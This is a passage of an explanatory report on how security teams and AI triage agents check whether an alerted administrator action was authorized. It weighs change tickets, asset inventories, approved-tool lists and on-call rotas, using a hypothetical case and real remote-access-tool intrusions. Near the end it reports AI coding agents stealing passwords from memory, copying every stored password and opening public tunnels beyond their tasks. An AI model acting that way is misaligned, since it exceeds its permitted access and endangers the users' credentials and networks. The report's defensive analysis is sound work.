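The path requirement applies unchanged to administrative activity. For Lee's installation at 02:14, a search would start at DB-07, look for a record of planned work on that server, and check whether the record connects to Lee. The closest equivalent of an appointment is a change ticket. A ticket for someone else to do maintenance on DB-07 would not explain Lee's installation, just as Alice's appointment with another doctor does not explain Dr. Dave's access to her record. An ordinary database query can make this check, so an agent does not have to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

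Matching only the person and the machine, however, would show much less in an IT department. Few hospital users open a given patient's record, so a link between a user and a patient is informative. If ten administrators looked after 200 servers and each worked on 100 of them in a typical week, half of all possible pairs of administrator and server would occur in ordinary work, compared with three in 10,000 at Michigan. Links through teams would connect almost every administrator to every server. A useful template for administrators would also have to compare the action and the time.

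The two settings also differ in how long they can wait for records. Fabbri, who by then ran a company in this field, pointed out in Bill Siwicki's article *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that a doctor may write a note 24 hours after seeing the patient. Checks made at the moment of access therefore raise more false alarms than checks made hours or a day later. A hospital that audits for snooping can often accept that delay, but a SOC that waited a day for Lee's paperwork could leave an intruder inside DB-07 during that time.

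Hospitals have another advantage. They can't treat patients without booking appointments and ordering tests, so these records exist whether or not anyone audits the access log. But an administrator can often restart a service or install a tool without creating any record except the log entry that triggered the alert. The University of Michigan's patent suggests using the method on corporate and government records too, but it can only work where staff write down the reasons for their work.

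Even at Michigan, the method did badly for some teams that serve the whole hospital. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology, paging and information services, and the nurses who help other wards with intravenous lines. Fabbri and LeFevre noted that their data did not record why each of those nurses had treated a patient. System administrators work similarly, on other departments' machines and often at short notice, so an IT department that records only its larger changes should expect many legitimate actions to remain unexplained.

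## Matching activity to change tickets

Administrators do much of their work without a recorded schedule, but many organizations require a change ticket before anyone alters an important system. A ticket can name the person, machine, work and time, so it can supply the specific authorization a SOC needs to close an alert. An analyst or agent still has to check that the ticket covers the event in the alert, and not just other work on the same night.

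### The life of a ticket

Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, describe the process at ING, a multinational bank based in the Netherlands. A change there goes through five stages:

1. Logging: staff register the planned work in the ticketing system and describe it.
2. Assessment and planning: they estimate how likely the change is to fail and how much damage that would do, and note which other teams and changes it depends on.
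3. Approval: an approval group judges whether the change is ready, and the product owner accepts the risks of anything that goes into live use. ING cancels changes that nobody approves.
4. Implementation: the team does the work within the agreed time window.
5. Evaluation and closure: staff check the result, reverse the change if necessary, and record a closure code such as "successful" or "failed".

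The bank ING assigns each change to a single team. Each change ticket covers at least one configuration item, a machine, program or other component that the bank tracks. At least two independent reviewers must approve each change before deployment.

A closure code is weaker evidence than an approval, because it is only somebody's report of what happened. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents on professional work, includes a task about an online shop whose staff closed a ticket for security improvements as "Implemented" without verifying the work. Several improvements were missing from the live systems, and an attacker downloaded a configuration file that one of the missing improvements should have protected.

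ING follows ITIL, a widely used set of IT service practices that distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is low-risk, well documented and, by the software company BMC's definition, needs no additional authorization. The organization's approval of the procedure therefore serves as a standing authorization, and a ticket for a single change shows only that someone used the procedure.

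A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide to the process, an advisory board may advise on high-impact changes, but the current approach encourages organizations to delegate the decision, for example to peer reviewers or automated tests. An analyst who requires a senior manager's name on every ticket will therefore reject some valid ones.

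Emergency changes restore a service or fix an urgent fault. ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial guide to the newest version of ITIL, describes their authorization as expedited and notes that staff may assess them less thoroughly. Tickets for emergency changes are the most likely to be brief or late.

### Five conditions for a match

A ticket matches an event only if it meets all five conditions in this pseudocode:

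```
compare(event, ticket):
    actor    = event.person is among ticket.assigned_people
    target   = event.machine is among ticket.listed_machines
    action   = event.action falls within ticket.approved_work
    time     = ticket.window_start <= event.time <= ticket.window_end
    approval = ticket.approved_at < event.time

    if any of the five is false:   return "no match"
    if any of the five is unknown: return "unknown"
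    return "match"
```

A single ticket has to pass every check. If an agent matches the actor to one ticket and the target to another, neither ticket authorizes the activity, because each approves other work. For a standard change, the approved window is the period for which the organization has approved the procedure, and the approved people are those allowed to carry it out.

The "unknown" result matters because tickets and logs are often incomplete. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes the same three outcomes for monitoring AI agents at work. A match is true only when the event satisfies every constraint, and false when well-established facts contradict one. If the identity, timing or source quality remains unclear, the result is unknown. The proposal is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on real systems.

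If one ticket fails to match, another may still cover the event. If none does, the alert is unresolved.

Code can decide most of the conditions if staff fill in the ticket properly:

| Condition | What code can compare | When someone must read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The account's owner with the people or team on the ticket | The ticket names the person only in its description |
| Target | The machine with the ticket's list of components | The list is empty or names only a broad service |
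| Action | A program name, version or command, if the ticket lists them | The ticket describes the work in ordinary sentences |
| Time | The event time with the approved window | The description adds a condition, such as "after the backup finishes" |
| Approval | The approval time in the ticket's history with the event time | The approver set conditions in a comment |

The target of a change can be hard to check because the ticket may not name it in a structured field. *FIXME* (2021), a paper on cloud reliability, describes change records with structured fields for dates, team, state and configuration items. But when a change deploys a container image (a packaged copy of a program), the image's name usually appears only in the free text. The software in *FIXME* searches the text for the name and, if it finds none, infers one from similar past changes. This is reasonable when looking for the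 cause of an outage, but an inferred name does not show that anyone approved that target.

The action is the part of a match that most often requires reading free text, and a language model can do much of that reading. Under Brömme's rules, a model's output alone cannot establish a match. The system must keep the model's input, output and version as evidence, and a written policy must set how much that evidence counts. For example, a SOC could require the model to cite the sentence that permits the action, so an analyst can check it in seconds.

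### An approved upgrade and an unapproved tool

Suppose Lee does have a ticket for the night of the alert. It permits Lee to upgrade a database agent (a small monitoring program, not an AI agent) on DB-07 from 01:00 to 03:00. A manager approved the ticket the previous afternoon. At 02:14, Lee's account installs the remote-support tool.

| Condition | Ticket | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Lee | Lee's account | True |
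| Target | DB-07 | DB-07 | True |
| Action | Upgrade the database agent | Install a remote-support tool | False |
| Time | 01:00 to 03:00 | 02:14 | True |
| Approval | Previous afternoon | 02:14 | True |

Four of the five conditions hold, but the result is "no match". An intruder using Lee's account who had seen the maintenance calendar would produce this pattern.

An AI agent that checks only the maintenance window would search for changes scheduled at 02:14, find the upgrade, report that the activity took place during planned maintenance and close the alert. An agent that also checked the person and the machine would close it with even more confidence. Current instructions may not prevent this. The system that Tsegai and colleagues built can close an alert on affirmative evidence that the activity is benign, and a model could easily count a maintenance ticket as that evidence. Its prompt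 for the final decision includes a warning against treating an alert as part of an attack merely because there is other malicious activity on the machine. An agent also needs a warning against treating activity as approved merely because other work on the machine was approved.

Matching alerts to change windows by time alone is almost useless in a large organization. Kapel and colleagues studied 175,000 changes that ING closed in one year, or about 20 an hour. If every window lasted two hours and the work were spread evenly across the year, about 40 windows would be open at any moment. Nearly every alert, harmless or not, would then match an open change, so a match would barely change the odds of an attack.

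Requiring the machine to match as well makes coincidental matches much rarer. If the bank had 10,000 servers and each change affected one of them, only 0.4% of servers would have an open window at a given moment. But a careful intruder can choose an account, server and hour that match a ticket, and then only the action condition can expose the intrusion.

Lee might still have installed the tool for the vendor's engineer, this time because the upgrade failed. If the ticket's plan allowed for remote help from the vendor, the installation would be within scope. Otherwise Lee would have to ask the manager to extend the approval.

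### How tickets and events fall out of step

Some tickets are so broad that nearly any event would match them. Suppose a ticket permits the ten-person database team to do "maintenance" on 200 servers throughout a 48-hour weekend. It covers ten people and 9,600 server-hours, compared with one person and two server-hours for Lee's upgrade. A match on actor, target and time would be weak evidence that an event was authorized, because an intruder using any of the ten accounts on any of the servers that weekend would also match. The SOC could accept such a ticket for a named routine, like installing the month's patches, and ask for a narrower record for everything else.

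The word "maintenance" is too vague even on a ticket for one server. It neither includes nor excludes a remote-support tool, so the action condition is unknown. Busy staff have little reason to be more precise. At ING, an automated risk score depends on the detail people enter, yet the field that identifies the product behind the change was filled in on only half the tickets.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems for running IT services, describes a more exact form of approval, in which a written procedure specifies the action and the organization's rules limit its target, parameters, permissions and approval. If a ticket listed the program and version as parameters, code could reject the remote-support tool without interpreting any prose.

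A ticket filed after the work can look like one filed before it, because the engineer may enter the actual working hours as the planned window. The activity then fits the window perfectly, so the comparison has to use the approval time that the ticketing system recorded automatically, not a date the engineer typed. Staff may also edit the description after approval, so the activity has to be compared with the version the approver saw. Brömme would let a late record change an earlier finding but not erase it.

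If ten people share an account called "dbadmin", the log can't establish that Lee used it, even when Lee holds the only ticket for that night. Some organizations keep shared passwords in a vault that each person must open with a personal login. The vault's log can then connect the session to Lee, or at least to Lee's personal account.

Time zones can produce false matches as well as false mismatches. Suppose staff enter Lee's window as 01:00 to 03:00 local time, which is two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while the server logs events in UTC. The approved window is then 23:00 to 01:00 UTC. Software that ignores the difference would accept an event logged at 02:14, which is 04:14 local time and more than an hour too late. It would also reject legitimate work done at 02:14 local time, which is logged as 00:14. CloudBees' *Manage ServiceNow change requests* describes software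 that creates tickets in ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing product. The software treats planned times as UTC unless the ServiceNow installation has its own time-zone setting, so the same entry can mean different hours at different companies. Small differences between clocks are easier to handle, and Brömme suggests a fixed tolerance for them.

Work can also run past its approved window. If Lee opens a session at 02:50 and types a command at 04:30, the session began during the window but the command came after it ended. Overruns are common and mostly innocent, so a SOC should expect them and make tickets easy to extend. Changes that are designed to outlast the window are more worrying. An approved tool remains on the server until somebody removes it, and a task that Lee's account schedules at 02:30 may run the following week. The agent should check each later use of the tool or run of the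 task against the authorization records for the time it happens.

### Reconciling changes with approved work

Security teams compared system changes with approved work long before they had AI agents. The practice grew out of file integrity monitoring. MITRE's *File Integrity Monitoring* describes how a tool such as Tripwire on Unix takes a snapshot of important files, then scans them again later and reports any differences.

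Payment companies have to match changes to approvals. *PCI Requirement 11.5* (Bartels, 2018) quotes the then-current version of the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which required organizations to alert staff to unauthorized changes in critical files and to compare those files at least weekly. Requirement 11.5.2 of version 4.0.1, which WithPCI reproduces, keeps both duties. A scan alone can't identify unauthorized changes because it finds approved ones too, so someone also needs a record of what the organization approved.

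The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US government agencies and many companies use. It covers both recording approved changes and detecting unauthorized ones. Its main change-control requirement, CM-3, requires organizations to decide which kinds of change need control, review and approve proposals, document the decisions, keep records of the changes and monitor the work. Stricter additions to CM-3 require automated tools that block changes until the right people approve them, and regular reviews to find unauthorized changes. A related requirement, SI-7, quoted in The Art of Service's *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes to software and information. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but left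 the change-control requirements as they were.

These standards leave open how closely a detected change must agree with its approval. The company that sells Tripwire describes several levels in Tripwire's *Integrity is Foundational*, and Lee's installation would fare differently at each:

| What the organization compares | Result for the 02:14 installation |
|---|---|
| The change window | Accepted |
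| The window and the machine | Accepted |
| The specific ticket | Depends on whether anyone compares the described work |
| A list in the ticket of files that the work will change | Rejected, because the tool's files are not on the list |

Tripwire's guide rates the first two levels as broad checks of minimal but important value. They are useful for reducing the number of file changes to review across thousands of machines, which Tripwire warns will overwhelm teams that don't reconcile at all, but they are not enough to close an alert about a remote-support tool. Products such as Netwrix's now automatically reconcile file changes with approved ServiceNow tickets and flag only the rest. How confident a reviewer can be that an unflagged change was authorized depends on the level at which the product compares changes with tickets.

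File monitoring also has gaps. A weekly scan that finds a new program on Sunday can't show whether it arrived during Tuesday's approved window or on Thursday night, so an organization can meet the payment standard's minimum and still be unable to check when a change happened. A simple snapshot also doesn't identify who made the change. Newer tools record both. Wazuh's *File integrity monitoring* describes a feature that uses the operating system's audit records to report who changed a file, when, and what they changed. Even with these tools, an intruder who only reads data or opens a remote session may leave every monitored file unchanged.

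### Tying privileged access to a ticket

An organization can establish the actor, target and time before the work starts by granting administrator rights only when someone presents a ticket. Without a ticket, Lee's account could not install software on DB-07. To do the upgrade, Lee would request temporary rights, and the system would store the ticket number with the request.

The ticket number helps only if software checks it. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which grants temporary administrator roles, can require a ticket number but does not compare it with any ticketing system. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes the field as "information-only". An intruder with Lee's login could therefore enter an old or invented ticket number. Administrators can set the role to last up to 24 hours, far longer than Lee's two-hour window.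 They can also require a second person to approve each request, and that approval is stronger evidence than the ticket field.

Other products do look up the ticket. Delinea's *Specify a Privilege Elevation Validator* describes a setting that runs a script to check the ticket before granting higher privileges. If the script gets no answer within a time limit, two minutes by default, the check fails and Lee has to wait. Delinea's *Privilege Access Workflow Using Incident and Change Management* describes a workflow that ties access to the person assigned to the ticket and can limit it to the systems the ticket lists. Red Hat (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which automation grants access only during the approved window and removes it at the end.

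In Conclusion Xforce's *Least Privileged access in ArgoCD*, a practitioner connects ServiceNow to Argo CD, a tool for deploying software. The code confirms that the change concerns the right component, has approval and has reached the "Implement" stage. But its two date checks are meant only to limit the number of results, so they accept any change that starts no earlier than a week ago and ends no later than a week from now. The practitioner also found no way to set the length of access from the ticket, so the permissions could outlast the approved window.

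BeyondTrust's *EPM JIT* works in the opposite direction. A request for access creates the ServiceNow ticket, and the approver's decision goes back to the access system. No one has to match the two records because they concern the same request. But the ticket may contain little beyond what the user wrote, so its value depends on how carefully the approver checks it.

Permission to enter DB-07 for an upgrade does not cover everything Lee could do there. The security company Silverfort says its product checks for approval, the correct user and the approved timeframe. It does not list the user's action as a check, and an access system can seldom check that in advance because most administrator roles allow far more than one ticket requires. If Lee's account obtained rights through the upgrade ticket and then installed the remote-support tool, all three checks would pass.

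Recorded sessions can fill that gap. Some organizations make administrators connect through a gateway that stores every command or a video of the screen. A recording stored under the ticket number would let an analyst or agent compare the commands with the approved work and find the installer at 02:14. NIST asks organizations that adopt its stricter access controls to log the access people use to make changes, so they can act if they later discover an unauthorized change. For selected systems, it also requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change. An intruder with only Lee's password would then need a second person's help.

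### Reviewed code as the approval

Many teams now configure servers through infrastructure code, text files that describe how each machine should be set up. An engineer proposes an edit, a colleague reviews it, and the version-control system stores the approved edit as a commit that records its author and exact content. Automated software called a pipeline then applies the commit to the machines.

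Such a commit can work like the file list at the top of Tripwire's scale, and engineers produce it as part of their work. If the database team managed DB-07 this way, Lee's upgrade might be a one-line edit that replaces one version number with another. Code could then check the action condition, which is hard to check against an ordinary ticket, by comparing the installed programs with the approved files. It would find no line for a remote-support tool.

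When teams build machines from templates, Tripwire recommends that staff destroy any running copy that differs from the approved template, then make any necessary correction in the template itself. This works well for web servers that a team can rebuild in minutes, but much less well for a database server such as DB-07, because it holds data and an outage may stop the business.

A commit also needs a link to the logged event. The log may show only that the pipeline's account changed DB-07, and every engineer's work goes through that account, so the pipeline has to record which commit it applied, to which machine and when. Code approval may not show when the change is scheduled, since a team can review an edit on Monday and deploy it on Friday. The CloudBees software can create a ServiceNow change request from within the pipeline, with planned start and end times, so the ticket can supply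 those times when the commit doesn't.

ING's records of pipeline releases include the product owner's approval, peer reviews of the code and related changes, which is close to what a full match requires. The main limit is coverage, since Kapel and colleagues could find release data for only 23.1% of the bank's changes. An administrator who logs in at night to restart a failed service or examine a fault may produce no commit, and alerts often come from these hands-on sessions.

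## What asset inventories, approved-tool lists and on-call records can establish

An administrator who logs in at night to examine a fault often has no ticket. The SOC can still check three records that many IT departments keep: an inventory of machines, a list of approved tools and an on-call rota. Staff maintain these for other purposes, such as tracking equipment or contacting the right engineer, and seldom use them to approve a particular action. At most, these records give standing authorization. More often they give context that helps an analyst test an explanation but does not replace an approval.

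### Asset inventories

An asset inventory lists an organization's machines and systems. The IT department usually keeps it, sometimes alongside a second list that property staff use to track what the organization owns. The useful fields for checking an alert are the machine's name, address, owner, purpose and criticality (how much harm an outage or breach would do), and the date someone last checked the entry.

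The inventory entry for DB-07 might describe a critical customer database that belongs to the head of the database team. An analyst would learn what work to expect there and who could approve it. The analyst needs to know the owner even when a ticket exists, because an approval counts only if it came from someone with authority over the machine. The database's criticality shows how much harm wrongly closing the case could do, but not whether Lee had permission.

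An inventory is more useful for contradicting an explanation than for confirming one. Suppose a payroll server starts running a network scanner, a program that probes other machines to see which services they offer. Payroll work doesn't require scanning, so the server's inventory entry is evidence against any claim that the scan was routine. The entry for DB-07 can't show whether Lee or an intruder installed the remote-support tool, because the tool is plausible on a database server in either case. Most administrative actions on most servers are likewise plausible whether an administrator or an intruder took them.

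Activity that contradicts a machine's inventory entry does not prove an attack. A network engineer may have borrowed the payroll server for a test, or the server may have a new job that nobody entered in the inventory. Some machines have such a narrow purpose that their entry does support an innocent explanation. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts explained a vulnerability scan by looking up the machine's role in the asset database. An entry that identifies a machine as a scanner is close to standing authorization for scanning, but it would also make scans by an intruder who took over that machine look legitimate.

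Inventories are often too incomplete to support even these uses. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) tracks its laptops, phones and servers in a database. Its Office of Inspector General reviewed all of the more than 25,000 records for *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026). About 78% had nothing in the "assigned to" field, which normally names the person responsible for the device. Over 2,500 had no asset tag, the identifier that ties a record to a physical machine, and some still assigned equipment to people who had left. The inspectors concluded that nobody could rely on the database to be complete or accurate. Some records with blank fields may be for spare equipment, but the figures also leave out any machine that has no record.

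NARA's equipment records became inaccurate after a contractor left in 2022 without handing over complete data and the agency did not promptly check what it had loaded. Afterwards, nobody did the monthly comparison of equipment records with reports of departing staff. The IT department also kept machines under its own codes after issuing them to other offices, because its staff found that simpler. An analyst who looked up such a machine would find the IT department listed as accountable instead of the office that used it.

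The US Department of Justice's inventory was in better condition. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) found incomplete and outdated system records but judged most of the deficiencies minor. Two government audits cannot establish what is typical of companies, but they do show that an agent should treat a blank field as unknown and should not treat a missing entry as a sign of a rogue machine. A NARA official told the inspectors that virtual machines (servers simulated in software) did not belong in the database. If DB-07 were virtual, its absence from such a hardware inventory would be correct.

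### Approved-tool lists

An approved-tool list records which software the organization has agreed to use. IT or security staff keep it, and in its simplest form it is only a column of product names. An analyst can use it to check whether the organization accepts a product, but not to identify who installed a particular copy or who controls it.

That gap matters most for remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which includes remote-support tools like the one on DB-07. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress found attackers using legitimate RMM software in 45% of the incidents it recorded on computers and servers in the first quarter of 2026. Because this is a share of incidents, it doesn't show how many RMM installations are malicious. In one case, a fake service agreement led a victim to install an RMM tool called Tiflux.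 The intruder then used Tiflux to install UltraVNC, Splashtop and ScreenConnect on the same machine, so removing any one of the four tools would have left the intruder with other ways in.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US state and local governments, advise organizations to:

- audit their machines for remote-access tools;
- block RMM software they have not authorized;
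- use authorized RMM software only over approved routes, such as a virtual private network;
- block connections on the network ports that RMM tools commonly use.

An organization that followed this advice would have blocked most of the tools in the Tiflux case, unless they were on its approved list. It would still have to decide whether each copy of an allowed tool was legitimate.

#### From the product to the tenant

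ScreenConnect, made by ConnectWise, shows why a product name is not enough to establish that a tool is authorized. Each customer controls its computers from its own server or its own tenant, a separate area of ConnectWise's cloud service. The client program on each computer takes commands from the server specified in its installer. An attacker can therefore set up a server and trick people into installing a genuine client that connects to it. Blackpoint Cyber's *ScreenConnect Abuse Surges in Rogue Access Campaigns* describes a campaign in which fake Zoom invitations prompted people to install a software update that was actually ScreenConnect. At a company that uses ScreenConnect, a check of the product name alone would accept this copy.

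A valid digital signature also doesn't show that an organization approved a program. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack that used fake workplace programs to install RMM tools. The attackers had signed the files with a certificate issued to TrustConnect Software. A signature only identifies the certificate holder and shows that nobody has altered the file since signing.

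The server's address is better evidence, and an analyst can often read it in the log because the start-up command for ScreenConnect's client includes it after "h=". Elastic's detection rule *Newly Observed ScreenConnect Host Server* raises an alert when a machine connects to a ScreenConnect server not recently observed. Under the rule's instructions, the analyst confirms that the organization approves ScreenConnect and that the server is a known one. But the rule excludes every address in ConnectWise's official cloud. An attacker who opened an account there would not trigger it, so the approved-tool list should include the exact address of the organization's own tenant.

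#### From the tenant to the person

An attacker may control even the correct tenant. Sophos' *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream* describes a January 2025 intrusion at a managed service provider, a company that runs other companies' IT. An administrator there followed a link in an email that imitated a ScreenConnect login alert. The link led to a fake login page that captured the administrator's password and one-time code, which the attacker used to enter the provider's real tenant with full privileges. The attacker then installed a second copy of ScreenConnect, connected to the attacker's own server, on machines at several of the provider's customers, and ransomware followed.

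| Question | Attacker's session in the provider's tenant | Attacker's own copy of ScreenConnect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product approved? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it connect to the provider's tenant? | Yes | No |
| Did the provider's staff start it? | No, but the log shows an administrator's account | No, but the installation came from an administrator's account |

Checking the tenant would have exposed the second copy, but not the session that installed it. To close an alert, an analyst therefore needs to establish both that the installation connects to the organization's own tenant and that the organization's staff started it. An approved-tool list can supply the tenant's address and the accounts allowed to use it, but cannot show who was using an account.

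In another attack, on 11 November 2026, the commands may not have come through a staff account. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports that an intruder with access to several customers' ScreenConnect control panels installed rogue copies of the software on at least 288 computers in 48 organizations. About a third of the computers received a copy within ten minutes and the rest within about 90. The malware stopped each genuine client and replaced it with the rogue one, using the genuine client's code libraries so that the machine looked normal.

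Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an add-on from an independent developer that lets other software control ScreenConnect. RMM+ accepts a shared key instead of a personal login, and in two versions the key was blank by default. A shared key does not identify who sent a command, even if the command was approved. The next day, it was still unclear how the intruder first gained access. *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026) quotes Huntress as suspecting stolen credentials or hijacked technician sessions.

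The attack also shows how approvals become outdated. Most of the RMM+ installations that Huntress reviewed looked legitimate, and staff had usually added them for a project and then left them in place. A list that named only ScreenConnect would not have recorded the add-on or the end of the project. Lists of permitted users also become outdated. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports an audit of 52 people who had used their own devices for work and left the US tax service between February and July 2025. The agency had not removed access from personal devices for 23 of them (44%). It removed the access a day after the auditors raised the matter in October, and it had evidence that none of the 23 had reached its network after leaving.

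An approved-tool list can also omit legitimate tools. Outside suppliers sometimes provide support with a different RMM tool from the one their client uses, according to Silent Push's *Threat Actors Still Leveraging Legit RMM Tool ScreenConnect for Persistence in Cyberattacks*. If the vendor of DB-07's software does this, Lee's installation may be legitimate even though the tool is not on the list. A useful entry would therefore record the product, its add-ons, the tenant, the permitted users and machines, any associated supplier, the approver and an expiry date.

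#### When the approved software is itself malicious

In March 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, received versions of its desktop app that contained malware. Attackers had broken into the systems 3CX used to build the app, so the malicious versions came through its normal channels with its signature. A customer who checked them against a detailed approved-tool list would have found that the product, publisher and source all matched, and often that the employee was entitled to use the app. At first, some customers whose security software flagged the app thought the alerts were false alarms.

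No approved-tool list could have prevented this, because each entry records a decision made before the new version existed. Approving each version separately would help only if someone examined it first. Waiting before every update would give other people time to discover malware, but it would also delay urgent fixes, such as the one ConnectWise released in September 2026 for a ScreenConnect flaw with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

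*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. An investigation agent should therefore limit what it excuses on the basis of a list match. An entry for a telephone app covers making calls and installing ordinary updates, but not downloading further programs from an unfamiliar server or reading saved browser data, even if the app is genuine.

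### On-call records

An on-call record, or rota, names the person who must respond if a system fails outside office hours. Each technical team usually keeps its own, often in software that also sends the alarm (a "page") to the engineer's phone. The main fields are the person on call, the start and end of the shift, the services covered and a backup who receives the page if nobody responds.

The on-call rota shows who the organization expected to be working. If Lee was on call for the databases, activity from Lee's account at 02:14 is less surprising than it would be from an accountant's. But being on call does not authorize Lee to install anything. If a standing authorization lets staff on duty make urgent repairs, the rota shows whom it covered that night. An analyst would still have to establish that there was a fault and that installing a remote-support tool was part of repairing it.

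A page is often more informative than the rota. If monitoring software detected a database failure at 02:10 and paged Lee, who acknowledged the page at 02:12, there was a reason for someone to work on DB-07 at 02:14. The software generated the page, so neither Lee nor an intruder with Lee's password wrote it. However, an intruder could cause a fault on purpose or wait for a real one before acting.

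If an intruder uses Lee's stolen password while Lee is on call, the rota matches the intruder's activity just as it would match Lee's. A match is weaker evidence that the work is harmless if the intruder can read the rota. Suppose a team of ten has one engineer on call at a time, and that engineer does 80% of the team's harmless night work. An intruder who stole one of the ten passwords and worked on a random night would match the rota 10% of the time, so a match would divide the odds of an attack by eight (0.80 / 0.10). An intruder who read the rota and waited for the right shift would match every time. If all intruders did so, a match would multiply the odds by 1.25 (1.00 / 0.80), making an attack slightly more likely.

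Many companies let all their technical staff read the on-call rota so that they know whom to call. An attacker who controls one of those accounts may be able to plan around the rota. In the Sophos case, the attacker logged in with the password and one-time code of an administrator at the provider. If that administrator had been on call, the rota would have given reviewers another reason to trust the session.

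Legitimate work can also fail to match the records. Suppose Lee cannot repair the database alone and phones Sam, a colleague who is not on the rota. Sam logs in at 02:40 and restarts a service on DB-07. An agent that treated the rota as a list of permitted people would count Sam's work as unauthorized, even though it may be what the head of the database team would want. Serious faults often involve several people, and the rota names only the first person to call and perhaps a backup.

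The incident record, if the team keeps one, is a better source of evidence about Sam. An entry in which Lee asked for Sam's help at 02:35 would connect Sam to the fault, and it would count as authorization if the organization lets on-call engineers call in teammates. An intruder using Lee's account could write the same entry, so it is only as trustworthy as that account. Without such a record, the agent should leave the alert on Sam's work unresolved.

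Rotas go out of date quickly because people swap shifts. If Lee and Sam swap Tuesday and Thursday by text and neither updates the rota, the rota will be wrong for both nights. An agent should also read the rota as it stood at the time of the event, because someone may have corrected it since, or an intruder who can edit it may have added a name.

### AI coding agents

Anyone using these three records to check activity assumes that a person is behind each account. AI coding agents weaken that assumption. They are language models that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, usually with the developer's own login and permissions. The log records those commands under the developer's account, but the developer may not know that they ran.

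SOCs have started to see many alerts about such agents. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated triage software. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Fishbein reports growth of 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, but elsewhere in the same post gives an 18-fold rise in six months. The post also uses the 685% figure both for growth in the number of alerts and for growth in their share of all alerts. These alerts are clearly increasing, but the inconsistencies leave the exact rate uncertain.

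Intezer classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. By its count, none of the attacks was a compromise caused by an organization's own agent. Intezer made these classifications itself and has a commercial interest in finding that SOCs receive large numbers of harmless alerts. It defines noise as legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before AI agents existed, and Fishbein does not report checking whether anyone had authorized the agents. The figures therefore support the claim that such alerts are rarely attacks, but not the claim that the activity was authorized.

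Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of the alerts automatically but gave only 79.8% a benign verdict. It must therefore have closed at least 1.9%, or roughly 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict. Only 5.4% reached a human analyst.

Some agents took actions that closely resembled intrusions and put passwords or networks at real risk, though apparently no attacker was involved. One agent, working inside the code editor Cursor, used a known technique for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, probably while debugging a program. Another copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to read one of them. A third opened a tunnel from a developer's machine to the public internet. An approved-tool list that named these agents would not have covered any of these actions.

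Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a risky command, but users can switch these prompts off. Fishbein identifies this as the main risk in the data. Switching them off also removes a possible authorization record, because nobody considers the command before it runs. An approved prompt at least shows that the user agreed to the command, although the user may have had no authority to approve it.

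A register of approved agents would therefore need much more than product names. Fishbein recommends running agents in isolated environments, setting a policy on what data they may share, and searching for disabled safeguards, unauthorized tunnels and risky grants of access to company accounts. Turned into fields that an analyst could compare with an event, that advice suggests a register containing:

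- the agent's name, publisher and permitted versions;
- the employees who may run it, and the manager who approved each of them;
- the machines or isolated environments in which it may run;
- the account it uses, preferably one separate from the employee's;
- the commands, passwords, networks and outside services it may use;
- whether the user must confirm each risky command;
- where it stores a log of its instructions and commands;
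- the date on which the approval expires.

The separate account would help an analyst most. If Lee's coding agent used Lee's login to install the remote-support tool, the log on DB-07 would show only Lee. The log on Lee's laptop might show that the agent had started the connection, but an analyst would need to know to look there. If the agent had its own account, its name would appear in the logs on both machines, and the analyst could check whether its entry in the register allowed it to work on DB-07. The organization would also have to decide whether a ticket in Lee's name covers work that Lee hands to an agent.

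### What each record can contribute to a match

A matching change ticket covers an event's actor, target, action, time and approval. Asset inventories, approved-tool lists and on-call records cover only some of these, even when they are accurate.

| | Asset inventory | Approved-tool list | On-call record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The machine's owner or usual user, not who acted | The accounts allowed to use the tool, if listed | The person expected to respond, not who used the account |
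| Target | The machine's identity, purpose and criticality | The tenant and machines for which the tool is approved, if listed | The services the shift covers, seldom named machines |
| Action | Can contradict an action that doesn't fit the machine's purpose | Permits ordinary use of the tool, not every command sent through it | None, unless a separate policy permits urgent repairs |
| Time | None, apart from when someone last checked the entry | The start and expiry of the approval, if listed | The shift, and the time of any page |
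| Approver | Who could approve work on the machine | Who approved the tool, if listed | None for the particular action |

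## Past cases, normal behaviour and the user's own word as substitutes for a record

Suppose the SOC finds no ticket for Lee's 02:14 installation, and no inventory, tool list or rota covers it. An analyst can still look up how colleagues closed similar alerts, compare the installation with Lee's usual work, or ask Lee. Some triage systems now do these things automatically. The results help show whether Lee or an intruder acted, but none of them alone shows that anyone approved the work.

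### Past cases

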